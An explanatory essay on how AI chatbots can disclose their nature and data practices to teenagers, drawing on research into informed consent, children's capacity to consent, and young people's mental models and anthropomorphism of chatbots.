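# How an AI assistant can explain itself so that young users understand

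## What a teenager agrees to, and what makes the agreement meaningful

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. Self-disclosure is the information that an assistant, or the product around it, gives users about what it is, how it uses their data and what its limits are. Some of this information appears as fixed text on a screen and some in the assistant's replies.

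Many of those people are teenagers. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots. Among 13- and 14-year-olds, 57% did, and about a quarter of that age group used one every day. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a newer survey, in which 73% of 13-year-olds had tried one. That figure is rough because the 1,211 respondents were aged 9 to 17, and only some of them were 13.

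Take an invented case. A 14-year-old has used an assistant for a few weeks, mostly for homework. One evening a screen comes up asking whether the assistant may save her chats and use them for training, and she taps "I agree". Training on chats means using people's conversations to build or improve later AI models. To know what she has just agreed to, she would need answers to quite a few questions:

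- What gets saved? Only the words she types, or photos, voice recordings and files too?
- How long does the company keep it, and who can read it?
- What does training do with a chat, and could something she wrote turn up in an answer to somebody else?
- Does her yes cover the chats she has already had, or only new ones?
- If she changes her mind next month, what happens to models that the company has already trained?
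- Does the assistant work any worse if she says no?

The button also bundles permission to save her chats with permission to train on them, so a single tap can't record which uses she accepts. She might well want the company to save her chats so that she can go back to her chemistry notes, but not want it to train on them. Some products add a memory feature, which stores details from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones, and she could reasonably want that and still refuse training.

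When a teenager agrees, she also does not yet know what her chats will contain. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the same Pew survey, reported that 54% of teens had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. She may agree with chemistry homework in mind and, some months later, write about a fight with her mother under the same permission.

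### What the product tells her, and where

The screen she tapped is a disclosure about data. Data disclosures cover what the company collects, stores, shares and trains on. They appear mostly in the sign-up screens, the privacy policy and the settings page, where a user would also look for a switch to turn training off. They tend to be the longest disclosures, and users see them when they most want to get on with something else.

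Disclosures about what the assistant is are much shorter. A banner at the top of the chat might read "You are talking to an AI", or the assistant might say so when a teenager asks whether it is a real person. The sentence is easy to read, but it doesn't explain how an AI works or how it differs from a person. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, describes chatbots as systems that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and predict likely outputs. The results sound human, although the system lacks human understanding and experience.

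A line under the text box may warn that the assistant makes mistakes, but more specific warnings about its limits usually have to come in the replies, because they depend on what the teenager has asked. For instance, the assistant can't examine a rash, and it may not know about something that happened this morning.

The source of a disclosure matters. People at the company write the sign-up screen once, and everyone sees the same text. The model generates a new reply each time, and as JCOTS points out, even the developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer. So if she asks the chatbot "do you keep what I tell you?" instead of reading the settings page, the reply might not match the page.

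### Consent, assent and permission

Consent is agreement by someone entitled to decide for themselves. A 14-year-old's tap can be consent if the law where she lives lets someone her age make this decision alone, and that age differs between countries. Otherwise she can only give assent, which is a minor's own agreement alongside a parent's permission, and the company has to get that permission from the parent.

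These terms come from the rules on research with children. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR under *§ 46.402 Definitions*, define assent as a child's affirmative agreement to take part, so merely failing to object does not count. The regulations set no single age for "children" and instead define a child as someone below the legal age, under local law, for consenting to the particular treatments or procedures in the study. *Assent in Research*, Teachers College, Columbia University's guidance for its researchers, explains that "affirmative" means the minor must actively show willingness, beyond complying with directions. Tapping the one brightly colored button on a screen seems closer to complying with directions than to actively showing willingness.

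The research rules don't bind a company that is only running a chatbot. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) explains that the predominant approach in the United States is notice and choice, in which an organization posts a notice and the law treats people as consenting if they keep using the service or don't opt out. European Union law relies instead on express consent. A teenager's silence could not enroll her in a university study of homework habits, but under a pure notice-and-choice regime it could let a company put her homework chats into a training set.

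### The conditions of informed consent

Research ethics also has the most developed account of what valid consent requires. Much of it goes back to the Belmont Report, which a US national commission issued in 1979. The report starts from the principle of respect for persons, which means treating people as capable of running their own lives and protecting those who are not, or not yet, fully able to. It derives three conditions for informed consent from this principle: information, comprehension and voluntariness.

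Information is the easiest to check. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Informed Consent*, a guide for medical researchers, lists what it should include: the procedure and its purpose, the risks and expected benefits, the alternatives, and a statement that the person can ask questions and withdraw at any time. Most of this applies to the 14-year-old's screen. A risk might be that a stranger reads what she wrote. To be honest about the benefits, the company would probably have to admit that they go mainly to itself and to later users, and only a little to her. The alternative is to keep using the assistant with training switched off, if the company allows that.

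The same guide defines comprehension as conveying the information in a manner and context that promotes understanding. This is a duty to present the information well, and a company could show a clear screen at a sensible moment and still leave many users with the wrong idea.

A teenager may understand every term and still not agree voluntarily. For example, the assistant might lock her out of a half-finished essay until she agrees, or show her the same request three nights in a row after she has said no.

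These conditions take for granted that the person is able to make the decision at all. An encyclopedia article on the concept, *Informed Consent*, makes the assumption explicit. In the analysis it describes, a person gives informed consent if and only if she receives a thorough disclosure, comprehends it, acts voluntarily, is competent to act, and consents. Competence is the addition that matters most for a 14-year-old. The usual term for the underlying ability is capacity to consent, and it has four parts:

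1. Understanding. She can take in the information, so that if someone asks, she can say that the company will save her chats and use them to build later models.
2. Appreciation. She sees that this applies to her own case, including what she typed last night about her best friend. Plenty of people can repeat a fact about "user data" without connecting it to anything they have written.
3. Reasoning. She can weigh the options, for example by setting a slightly better assistant next year against the chance that somebody reads the chat about her friend.
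4. Expressing a choice. She can say yes or no and make it clear which.

The tap is evidence of the fourth and of nothing else on the list.

A 14-year-old's capacity is what she could understand and decide given a decent explanation, while her comprehension is what she understood from the explanation she got. If she misunderstands the screen, the explanation on it may be at fault, so her mistake doesn't show that 14-year-olds can't decide such things. Capacity also depends on the decision. The Belmont Report ties the amount of protection to the risk of harm and the likelihood of benefit, and it notes that judgments about a person's autonomy will vary with the situation. She may be fully able to decide whether the company can keep a set of algebra exercises, but less able to decide about everything she will type before she turns 18. Judging how far these abilities have developed by 14 requires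 evidence about adolescents.

Agreement is meaningful when the person giving it understands the main terms, sees that they apply to her, is not under pressure and can change her mind. Both consent and assent can meet or fall short of this standard. If a teenager assents without understanding what she is agreeing to, a parent's permission doesn't make her assent meaningful.

### From a recorded click to demonstrated understanding

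"Informed consent" has two meanings that people often confuse. It can mean that a person understood something and authorized it, or that a transaction satisfied the institution's rules, with the right form on file. Digital services mostly collect the second kind. The company ends up with a log entry that records which account agreed to which version of the text, and when.

That is weak support for what consent has to justify. Solove borrows the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's phrase that consent works "moral magic", because it makes acts legitimate that would otherwise be wrong or illegal. If the girl's consent is what makes it acceptable to train on her private conversations, it seems fair to ask whether the log entry reflects real agreement. Legal scholars disagree about what to do if it usually doesn't. Some would give up on consent and regulate data practices directly, and some would tolerate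 it as a murky but useful tool.

In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) would rather repair consent through a legal standard of demonstrably informed consent. The party that drafts and designs the consent screen would have to produce reliable evidence that the person understood the consequential terms. Frischmann and Vardi (2025) had put forward the same idea for online contracts in general in *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design*. (Contract lawyers use "assent" to mean anyone's acceptance of terms, not the assent of minors.)

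Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* that a company should be able to show both that a person intended to consent and that she understood the important terms at the time. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, already makes companies prove consent, but Ma and colleagues read this as mainly covering the act of consenting, not verified understanding of specific terms. In their experiment, US parents made an imagined decision about a children's app. Among those who fell short on a quiz about the privacy policy but were still allowed by the design to agree to it, 97.3% did.

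To meet the standard, the product might ask the 14-year-old a couple of questions before the button works: "Will people at the company be able to read your chats?" and "If you turn this off next month, what happens to the chats it has already used?" The record would then include her answers as well as her tap. If she got one wrong, the product could explain that point again and repeat the question.

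An obvious objection is that this would be expensive and tedious. Frischmann and Rajtmajer reply that companies already do this kind of thing in online ethics courses, where employees have to answer questions before they can move on. Nancy Kim, who reviewed the earlier article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, sees some of the expense as useful. If firms had a duty to teach people what their terms mean, adding more terms would no longer be nearly free. The standard covers only the terms that matter, but somebody has to choose them, and a company that picks its own questions has a reason to pick easy ones.

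A harder problem is that a teenager could answer correctly just by remembering a sentence from the previous screen. That would show some understanding, but little about whether she appreciates what the agreement means for her, and nothing about whether she felt free to refuse. Demonstrably informed consent is also still a proposal, developed for consumers in general. For a minor, the questions would probably have to be about her own situation ("does this include what you wrote yesterday?") to be of much use.

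### Agreeing to a practice and knowing a fact

A company should ask a teenager's permission before it saves her chats or trains an AI on them. It doesn't need permission to tell her "This is an AI," because that is a fact she can't decline. If the banner with that message has an "OK" button, tapping it doesn't give the company permission for anything.

It is easy to mistake knowing about a data practice for agreeing to it. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, found that 71% correctly said chatbots might use what people tell them for training. They could know this about chatbots in general without having agreed to it, or even noticed that it applied to the app on their own phone.

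The girl needs to understand both the facts and the requests for permission, and a mistake about a fact can undermine a permission. If she half believes that the assistant is a sort of friend who keeps secrets, she will tell it more, and she will agree to "save my chats" with the wrong idea of who is keeping them. When she has misunderstood a fact, it should be explained again, and she can keep chatting in the meantime. But if she has misunderstood the training request, the company doesn't yet have her agreement and should keep training off until it does.

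## How the capacity to consent develops

When a 14-year-old taps to consent, nobody can tell from the tap whether she could have decided well with a proper explanation. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have to judge whether a child can decide about a treatment or a clinical trial. They often use the word "competence" to mean enough capacity for the decision in question.

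### Nine-year-olds, 14-year-olds and adults

Much of this literature goes back to *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (Weithorn and Campbell, 1982), which compared 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21. Weithorn and Campbell described four medical problems (diabetes, epilepsy, depression and bedwetting) and their possible treatments to each person, and asked which treatment the person would choose and why. They also asked about the conditions themselves, including what happens if someone who takes insulin misses an injection, a question *Child's assent in research* quotes in an overview of such studies.

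The 14-year-olds chose similar treatments to the adults and understood the conditions and their consequences equally well. Their reasons were also comparable, except in the epilepsy case. The 9-year-olds understood less and reasoned less well, but they mostly made the same choices as everyone else, except in the depression case, where more of them chose a hospital stay. Weithorn and Campbell concluded that children as young as 9 could participate meaningfully in decisions about their health care, a weaker claim than saying they could decide alone.

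The 9-year-olds' results show that a child can pick the sensible option without much idea of why it is sensible, so the answer alone isn't enough to judge capacity. Similarly, a girl who turns training off may not understand what training is.

The finding about 14-year-olds also calls for some caution. The participants were white, middle-class Americans thinking about imaginary illnesses, and the "adults" were 18 and 21. A study this small can also miss a real difference between two groups. Woolard, Reppucci and Redding (1996) listed the study among the few then available and called the field's empirical foundation "fragile".

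### An interview for measuring capacity

Weithorn and Campbell tested nobody between the ages of 9 and 14, and nobody who had a real decision to make. A Dutch team later included both groups. *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR)* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2014) reported on 161 hospital patients aged 6 to 18, with an average age of 10.6, who were all eligible for real medical studies, including drug trials.

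The MacCAT-CR is an interview of about 15 to 20 minutes in which the interviewer explains the study to the patient and asks questions about the four parts of capacity. It was designed for adults, so Hein and colleagues reworded it so that an elementary school child could follow it and added questions about the influence of other people. They used the questions to measure the child's capacity, though similar questions can also test how good a notice is. Experts who knew the four criteria also judged each child's competence, and their judgments served as the reference standard.

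The experts judged 54 of the 161 children not competent, and 61 fell short on the interview. To see how well the two matched, the researchers calculated the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen child whom the experts judged competent has a higher interview score than a randomly chosen child whom they judged not competent. Guessing at random would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1. The interview reached 0.78, which is decent, but it still disagreed with the experts about a fair number of children.

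The researchers then did the same with age. They paired each child who was competent according to the interview with each child who was not, and checked how often the competent child was older. This time the area under the curve was 0.90, which means the competent child was older in about nine out of ten pairs.

The 0.90 shows how well age predicts the result of the interview, and the 0.78 shows how well the interview matches the experts' judgment, so the two figures don't show that age is a better test than the interview. Any errors in the interview also affect conclusions about age. The experts can be wrong too. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* (Hein, De Vries and colleagues, 2015), a paper on what the results mean for policy, cites research showing that doctors tend to judge a child competent when they agree with the child's decision.

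### What the cut-off ages mean for one child

Suppose a hospital adopts a simple rule and lets every child above a certain age decide about joining a study. The rule's sensitivity is the share of competent children whom it lets decide. Its specificity is the share of children who are not competent whom it keeps from deciding. If the hospital lowers the age, sensitivity goes up and specificity goes down. Hein and colleagues estimated three ages:

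- At 9.6 years, sensitivity was 90%. Only a tenth of the competent children were younger than this, so below 9.6 competence was unlikely.
- At 11.2 years, specificity was 90%. Only a tenth of the children who were not competent were older than this, so above 11.2 competence was probable.
- At 10.4 years, the best single cut-off, sensitivity was 81% and specificity 84%.

These percentages describe children whose competence the researchers already know. A doctor usually has the opposite problem: she knows how old the child is and wants to know whether the child is competent. The study's totals allow a rough answer. On the interview, 100 of the children were competent and 61 were not, so a cut-off of 10.4 would have sorted them approximately like this:

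| | Competent | Not competent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older than 10.4 | 81 | 10 | 91 |
| Younger than 10.4 | 19 | 51 | 70 |

About one in nine of the children above the age cutoff was not competent, and more than a quarter of those below it were competent. These proportions would be different in a group with a different mix of ages.

A 14-year-old is almost three years above the upper cut-off, so her chances are presumably better than eight in nine. But the study doesn't give her a personal probability. The average age in the sample was 10.6, so it probably included few people as old as she is, and all the participants were hospital patients. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers still need to replicate the results in a new group of children. They also note that the line between competent and not competent is partly a value judgment, since somebody has to decide how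 much capacity is enough.

### Enough capacity, or as much as an adult

Development looks more gradual in studies that compare children's scores with those of adults. In *Evaluating the Decisional Capacity for Informed Consent of Transition age Children*, Salayev, Aslanova and Munir gave healthy 11-, 12- and 13-year-olds and a group of adults a made-up research proposal with a consent form. They then assessed them with an Azerbaijani version of the University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent, which has ten questions worth up to two points each. The average score was 11.9 at age 11, 12.7 at 12, 14.0 at 13 and 16.0 among the adults. Salayev and colleagues found no particular age at which to set a cut-off.

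Whether a score of 14 is high enough depends on the study. *A culturally adapted brief intervention for post-traumatic stress disorder*, the plan for a trial in Botswana with people who have severe mental illness, sets the pass mark at 14.5, which the average 13-year-old would just miss. *SUCCEED Africa*, the plan for a study of people with psychosis in four African countries, treats only scores of 11 or below as a sign that someone lacks capacity, so the average 12-year-old would pass. Any "age of competence" therefore depends partly on the choice of pass mark.

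*Capacity to Consent to Research Among Adolescent-Parent Dyads in Rakai, Uganda* (2023) also used the MacCAT-CR, but found a later age than the Dutch one. Researchers interviewed 80 adolescents and their parents or guardians about joining a health study. The 15- to 19-year-olds scored about as well as their parents. The 10- to 14-year-olds scored three points lower than theirs on average, and the researchers suggested that this younger group might benefit from help with the decision. Because that average includes 10-year-olds, it probably understates a 14-year-old's capacity.

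The two sets of findings are compatible, because a child can be competent to decide about a study and still understand it less well than her mother does. The Dutch cut-offs mark the age at which most children reach an acceptable minimum, and Hein and colleagues expect children's decisions to keep improving after that.

### What matters besides age

In a further analysis of the Dutch children, age alone accounted for about 56% of the variation in who was competent, and intelligence added another 13%. Gender, ethnicity, family background and experience with illness made hardly any difference once the researchers had taken age and intelligence into account. The result for illness is a little surprising, because a child who has spent years in and out of hospitals might be expected to decide better about medical research. It also suggests that a teenager who has used a chatbot for months won't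 necessarily be better at deciding about her data, although the study didn't cover decisions about data.

The parts of capacity don't all develop at the same pace. Grootens-Wiegers, Hein and colleagues (2017), in *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents*, reviewed research in psychology and neuroscience and described roughly when the underlying skills develop:

- Expressing a choice mainly takes language, which children have to a reasonable degree from about 5.
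- Understanding takes attention and memory. Both improve a lot during elementary school, and by 10 to 12 children can recall information about as well as adults.
- Reasoning improves markedly between 8 and 11. Adults are still better than adolescents at identifying risks, but not at identifying benefits.
- Appreciation is the most demanding standard. It takes abstract thinking, because the child has to imagine consequences that she can't see or touch and connect them with her own situation.

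Some researchers think that cut-offs around 11 or 12 underestimate younger children. *Bodily integrity and autonomy of the youngest children* traces the belief in a threshold near 12 to the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. As a counterexample, the paper cites conservation, the idea that something can stay the same while its appearance changes. Piaget thought that children couldn't grasp this until about 6, but researchers with better methods found that 3-year-olds could. *Child's assent in research* cites a study of 163 people aged 5 to 21 by Abramovitch and colleagues, who concluded that most 5-year-olds could understand what they would be doing in a study if it wasn't too complex and someone explained it clearly.

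That condition applies at 14 as well, so a test result always reflects the explanation as well as the child.

### Calm decisions and heated ones

All these children made their choices in fairly calm conditions. Psychologists call such decisions "cold" and contrast them with "hot" decisions, which people make when they are excited or upset, under time pressure, or in front of friends.

In the Columbia Card Task, players turn over cards that can win or lose them points. In the cold version, they decide in advance how many cards to turn and don't learn the results until all the rounds are over. In the hot version, they turn one card at a time and see each result immediately. *Jokers in the deck* recounts that adolescents tended to take more risks in the hot version but not in the cold one.

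Friends can have a similar effect. *How does social evaluation influence Hot and Cool inhibitory control in adolescence?* describes a driving game in which adolescents took more risks when peers were present, while adults did not. It also notes that different social situations can either increase or reduce risk-taking.

The main evidence that the two kinds of decision-making mature at different ages comes from Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity*. They tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. Some tasks measured cognitive capacity, which cold decisions mostly draw on. For instance, participants repeated strings of digits backward and named as many words as they could in a minute. Other tasks measured what the researchers called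 psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself in emotional or risky situations. For these, participants answered questions about resisting peer pressure, chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, played a gambling game, and solved a puzzle that showed how long they paused before their first move.

Icenogle and colleagues found that cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and leveled off at around 16, while psychosocial maturity kept rising past 18. They call this difference a "maturity gap" and propose two legal age boundaries, one at perhaps 16 for unhurried decisions made without pressure, and another at 18 or later for situations where emotion or other people are likely to interfere.

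A 14-year-old has not reached the plateau on either measure. This is consistent with the Dutch study, because someone can understand a drug trial without an adult's memory for digits. But it means she has less spare mental capacity when the explanation is long or badly organized.

There are reasons to be cautious about the ages 16 and 18. The study compared different people at different ages and did not follow anyone as they grew up. Its averages also hide differences between countries and individuals. In Jordan and Kenya, psychosocial maturity didn't change significantly with age. Across the whole sample, age explained only about 9% of the differences in maturity, which means many 14-year-olds must have shown more restraint than many 20-year-olds.

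Later work has questioned both halves of the gap. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* combined four datasets with 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. Executive functions, the mental skills people use to plan, hold information in mind and control impulses, developed fastest between 10 and 15 and reached adult levels at 18 to 20. That is two to four years later than the age of 16 that Icenogle and colleagues reported.

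The evidence on hot decisions is even more mixed. The systematic review *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions* covered laboratory tasks of this kind. Four studies found that decisions got worse as puberty progressed, two found the opposite and three found no effect. The review was about puberty, which doesn't track age exactly, but a strong and general weakness in hot decisions should have produced more consistent results. It still seems likely that many teenagers make worse decisions in heated situations than in calm ones, but the laboratory evidence doesn't support a precise age at which this stops.

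Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues use the example of Elsa to show what the difference can look like in daily life. Elsa has had diabetes since she was 4, and at 10 she could manage her insulin pump with little supervision. When she moved to secondary school, she stopped checking her blood sugar there and kept the illness from her friends. At the pediatrician's office she was friendly and promised to do better, but at 14 she ended up in intensive care. She presumably still knew how insulin works, but she had to keep her promises at school, around her friends, rather than in the doctor's office where she made them.

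### From the clinic to the sign-up screen

A 14-year-old can arguably decide whether a company may train on her chats. She is well past the age at which most of the Dutch children could decide about a medical study, and agreeing to training won't make her physically ill. Hein and colleagues also expected children to find it harder to decide about risky or complicated studies, but found no clear relationship between competence and either risk or complexity. If difficulty matters so little, the finding about age might also apply to chatbots.

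But the Dutch figures show what children can do with a lot of help. Hein and colleagues note that when a child decides about a clinical trial, someone normally provides the information and goes over it again, and the child has time to think and to talk with her parents. They suggest that good information may be why the harder decisions caused no extra problems. Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues say that one might expect competence at 11.2 under favorable conditions, but that reaching this age doesn't imply competence for every decision in every situation.

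The girl with the sign-up screen has almost none of this. In the interview, a trained adult talks to the child and can notice when she looks confused, but the screen stays the same whether or not the girl understands it. The interviewer has set aside fifteen minutes, while the girl wants to get back to her homework and can dismiss the screen with one tap. Her parents may not be home. She could wait and ask somebody tomorrow, but only if the product lets her keep using it in the meantime.

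Research on criminal defendants also counts against applying an age of competence from one setting directly to another. Grisso (2003) reports a study that compared the abilities needed to stand trial in 927 American adolescents, some of them in juvenile detention, and 466 young adults. Those aged 15 and younger did worse than the young adults, and more of them were as seriously impaired as people whom courts have found incompetent. Adolescents also more often complied with authority when making choices such as whether to accept a plea agreement. A criminal case is far more frightening than a chatbot's settings, so the figures don't transfer. But the age group that did poorly in this study includes an age at which children in the Dutch study appeared comfortably competent.

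At the sign-up screen, she is probably bored and in a hurry. She has the time pressure of a hot decision without the emotion, since the screen isn't exciting and nobody is daring her to press the button. The heated moments come later, when she is upset and types something about her mother or her best friend. She is then deciding what to disclose, and the permission she gave at sign-up already covers it. She is a bit like Elsa, who agreed to a plan in a calm office and then had to live with it among her friends. Even if she decides carefully at sign-up, she has to predict how she will behave in a mood she isn't in.

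The consequences of letting a company train a model on the girl's chats are also much harder to picture than those of a medical study. A child in a trial can usually imagine the needle, the pills or the extra trips to the hospital, and a missed insulin injection soon affects a diabetic's body. The girl will most likely notice nothing that year. Any harm would involve people she has never met, or a system that doesn't exist yet.

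This puts appreciation most at risk, because the connection between "improving our models" and a child's chat last night is entirely abstract. A good interviewer would ask the child about her own case and wait for an answer. In the Dutch interview, the four parts of capacity behaved like a single trait, so a child who did well on one tended to do well on the rest. That may not hold on a screen, where nobody helps her apply a fact to herself.

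Next, she has to reason about the choice by weighing a small, certain benefit now (the screen goes away) against an uncertain harm that might come years later, and adolescents are worse than adults at spotting risks. Her values may also change, and she may care much more at 20 than at 14 about who reads her chats. Hein and colleagues raise the possibility that a child passes a competence interview but decides on the basis of "immature values" that the interview doesn't detect.

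The main risk to her understanding is a poor explanation. By 14, her memory and attention should be good enough to follow a short, clear account of what the company saves and why, so better writing could help most with understanding. Expressing a choice is the easiest part for her. She could do that at 5, as long as the screen offers the option she wants.

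## What young people believe about chatbots and data

Suppose the girl at the sign-up screen gets a clearer explanation that includes the sentence "We use your chats to improve our models." If she thinks of the assistant as a search engine, she may take this to mean that the company counts popular searches. If she thinks clever people write the answers, she may imagine an employee reading her chats to write better ones. If she thinks the assistant is getting to know her, the sentence sounds like good news, because she expects the assistant to understand her better next time. She knows every word in the sentence but could still misunderstand what she is agreeing to.

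Psychologists call a person's picture of how something works a mental model. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (Figueiredo, 2025) uses a definition in which people rely on these models to anticipate events and make decisions. Mental models also affect how people interpret mistakes. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarizes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how users react when ChatGPT produces nonsense. Users with a computer science background or a lot of practice saw the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, and found it uncanny. A warning that "the assistant can make mistakes" would fit what the experienced users already believed, but it might not mean much to someone who thinks the assistant acts on purpose.

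### How children think a chatbot finds its answers

Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning*, studied 106 American children in grades 3 to 8, who were roughly 8 to 14 years old. At a university outreach day, the children solved puzzles in which they had to work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. Then they wrote down whether an AI could solve the puzzles, and how. Their answers expressed three beliefs:

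- AI learns patterns from data (36%). A sixth grader wrote that if it gets enough data to train on, it can learn.
- AI applies rules or knowledge that people have given it (32%). A fourth grader thought it could solve the puzzles if its programmers could, and some children expected it to find similar puzzles online.
- AI is just smart (32%). One fifth grader's reason was "cause they are robots and are very smart".

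The belief that AI is just smart became less common with each grade and didn't appear after grade 6. By grade 7, most children who gave an explanation talked about patterns and data. So a 14-year-old probably no longer believes AI is just smart, although the study included only 13 seventh graders and 8 eighth graders, and families who go to a science event may know more than most. The researchers also drew fine distinctions between categories, counting "programmed with knowledge" as applying rules and "programmed to recognize patterns" as learning from data.

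Dangol and colleagues found no statistically significant link between children's beliefs and the kinds of AI they had used, though the result for chatbots came close to significance. A few weeks of homework help from an assistant probably won't teach a child how it works.

If a child believes that AI is smart by nature, the banner "You are talking to an AI" gives her a reason to believe the answers, which is roughly the opposite of its purpose.

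Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025), in *Ask Me Anything*, got more sophisticated answers from some younger children, but the children chose from a list of options. In 2023 they let pupils at an American school try a chatbot that answered questions about dinosaurs, sneakers and astronomy, then collected 31 survey responses from first, sixth and seventh graders. When the survey asked how the chatbot found its answers, the most popular option was "a smart computer program that learns from questions and answers", even among the first graders. A 7-year-old who recognizes that description as plausible might not have come up with it herself.

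Many young people compare chatbots to technology they already know. The children in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024) described ChatGPT as similar to Google or "like an advanced Alexa". They correctly thought it was limited by the data it had access to. But they also expected a computer to be good at facts and sums, and were surprised when ChatGPT got a multiplication wrong. Chatbots have become much better at arithmetic since then, which may strengthen this expectation and make the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

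Older students make the same comparison. *Thoughtful choices when upper-secondary school students use AI in their schoolwork* (Rörström, 2025) reports that Swedish upper-secondary students at first used ChatGPT much like a regular search engine and gradually got better at using it without learning more about the technology. The article covers a survey of 450 students and interviews with 12. In *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (2024), the most common idea among adults training to be physics teachers was that ChatGPT is a database. None of them gave a detailed description of a language model.

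Training a small language model seems to help students understand why such models make mistakes. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) asked 162 first-year university students in Finland why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The students then trained a tiny model in their browsers and watched its output change from random characters to something like sentences. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated from English, fell from 37 before the exercise to 10 afterward. The share of students who attributed the problems to the training data rose from 13% to 38%, though most still didn't mention the data. The study had no comparison group. Its participants were also adults with a week of coursework, so a couple of lines on a sign-up screen will presumably do less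 for a 14-year-old.

The idea that a chatbot works like a search engine is harder to correct than it used to be because it has become partly true. Some of the children who worked with Dangol and colleagues were sure that AI can't use Google, but the researchers point out that current models can search the web. Telling young users "this is not a search engine" would therefore mislead them into thinking the assistant can't search. It would be more accurate to tell them that the assistant composes its answers from patterns it learned in training and sometimes also looks things up.

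### Knowing it is a machine and treating it as a friend

Even a teenager with a decent idea of how the assistant works may treat it as company. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies of people under 18 using chatbots built on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that isn't human. The review identified four things that encourage it:

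- a humanlike persona, for example one with a voice, a backstory or the habit of saying "I" (19 studies)
- supportive companionship, in which the chatbot is friendly, encouraging and doesn't judge (16 studies)
- help that adapts to the child, as a good tutor's would (14 studies)
- a nonhuman character, such as a talking tree or an emu, whose responses are coherent (10 studies)

The examples of the tree and the emu suggest that conversation is enough to make a thing seem alive, whatever it looks like. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that giving a chatbot a robot's face may do less than designers hope. The girl's homework assistant has no face, but it says "I", praises her and adjusts its explanations to her mistakes.

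Eight of the studies described what the review calls dual consciousness. A child says, correctly, that people programmed the chatbot, and then asks it for its favorite color or whether it is happy. Jayathilake and Ma compare this behavior to suspending disbelief, as people do when they cry over a character in a film, and don't think such children are confused about reality.

A chatbot's reply can encourage this, as happened in the dinosaur and sneaker study. A seventh grader, whom Vahedian Movahed and Martin call Sophia, asked the chatbot for its favorite shoe brand. It answered that its "personal favorite is Nike", and she was excited because Nike was her favorite too. In the survey, a seventh grader of the same name, presumably the same girl, said she would tell the chatbot a secret.

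In *AI Is Turning Too Human*, Zhu (2026) used language models to sort 11,083 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for teenagers, dating from 2023 to July 2026. One poster complained that ChatGPT "got mad at me" and wondered if it was becoming conscious. Another had repeatedly gone to chatbots for emotional support and felt appreciated, but decided that it was "just artificial connection" and like talking to a mirror. The share of posts that mainly attributed human qualities to AI fell over the period. Nobody can verify the posters' ages, and people who post about AI may not be typical of teenagers who use it.

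*How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France in late 2025. Of the American teenagers, 46% described a chatbot they often used as machinelike and 40% as humanlike. In Brazil, 54% chose humanlike. These figures don't show how many teenagers think the chatbot has feelings, since "humanlike" could just mean that it writes well. But at least two-thirds in each country also called it warm.

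Children mostly continue to anthropomorphize chatbots as they get older, but in different ways. According to Figueiredo's summary of earlier research, younger children more readily attribute human traits to conversational programs, while 10- to 12-year-olds tend to look for companionship. In the review by Jayathilake and Ma, children of all ages asked chatbots about their favorite things, but only those about 7 and older confided secrets or family conflicts. Romantic relationships with chatbots appeared only among adolescents, though just one study reported them.

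The review also found that only older children, from about age 7, recognized disclaimers such as "As an AI language model...". This finding comes from two studies, and researchers have hardly studied children under 6, so the youngest may recognize such disclaimers too.

A 14-year-old very likely already recognizes the disclaimer that the assistant is a machine, so repeating it may add little. She may need help understanding what it means for the things she tells the assistant. A friend who says "I'm here for you" takes on some obligation to keep quiet about what she says next. The assistant can produce the same words without promising anything, and the company's rules determine what happens to her reply.

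### What teenagers think they are giving away

When a young user writes to a chatbot, the company that runs it may record the time and her device as well as her words. Someone could also draw conclusions from her messages, for instance that her parents have separated, if she keeps asking for help planning homework between two homes. She may think she has shared only the words she typed.

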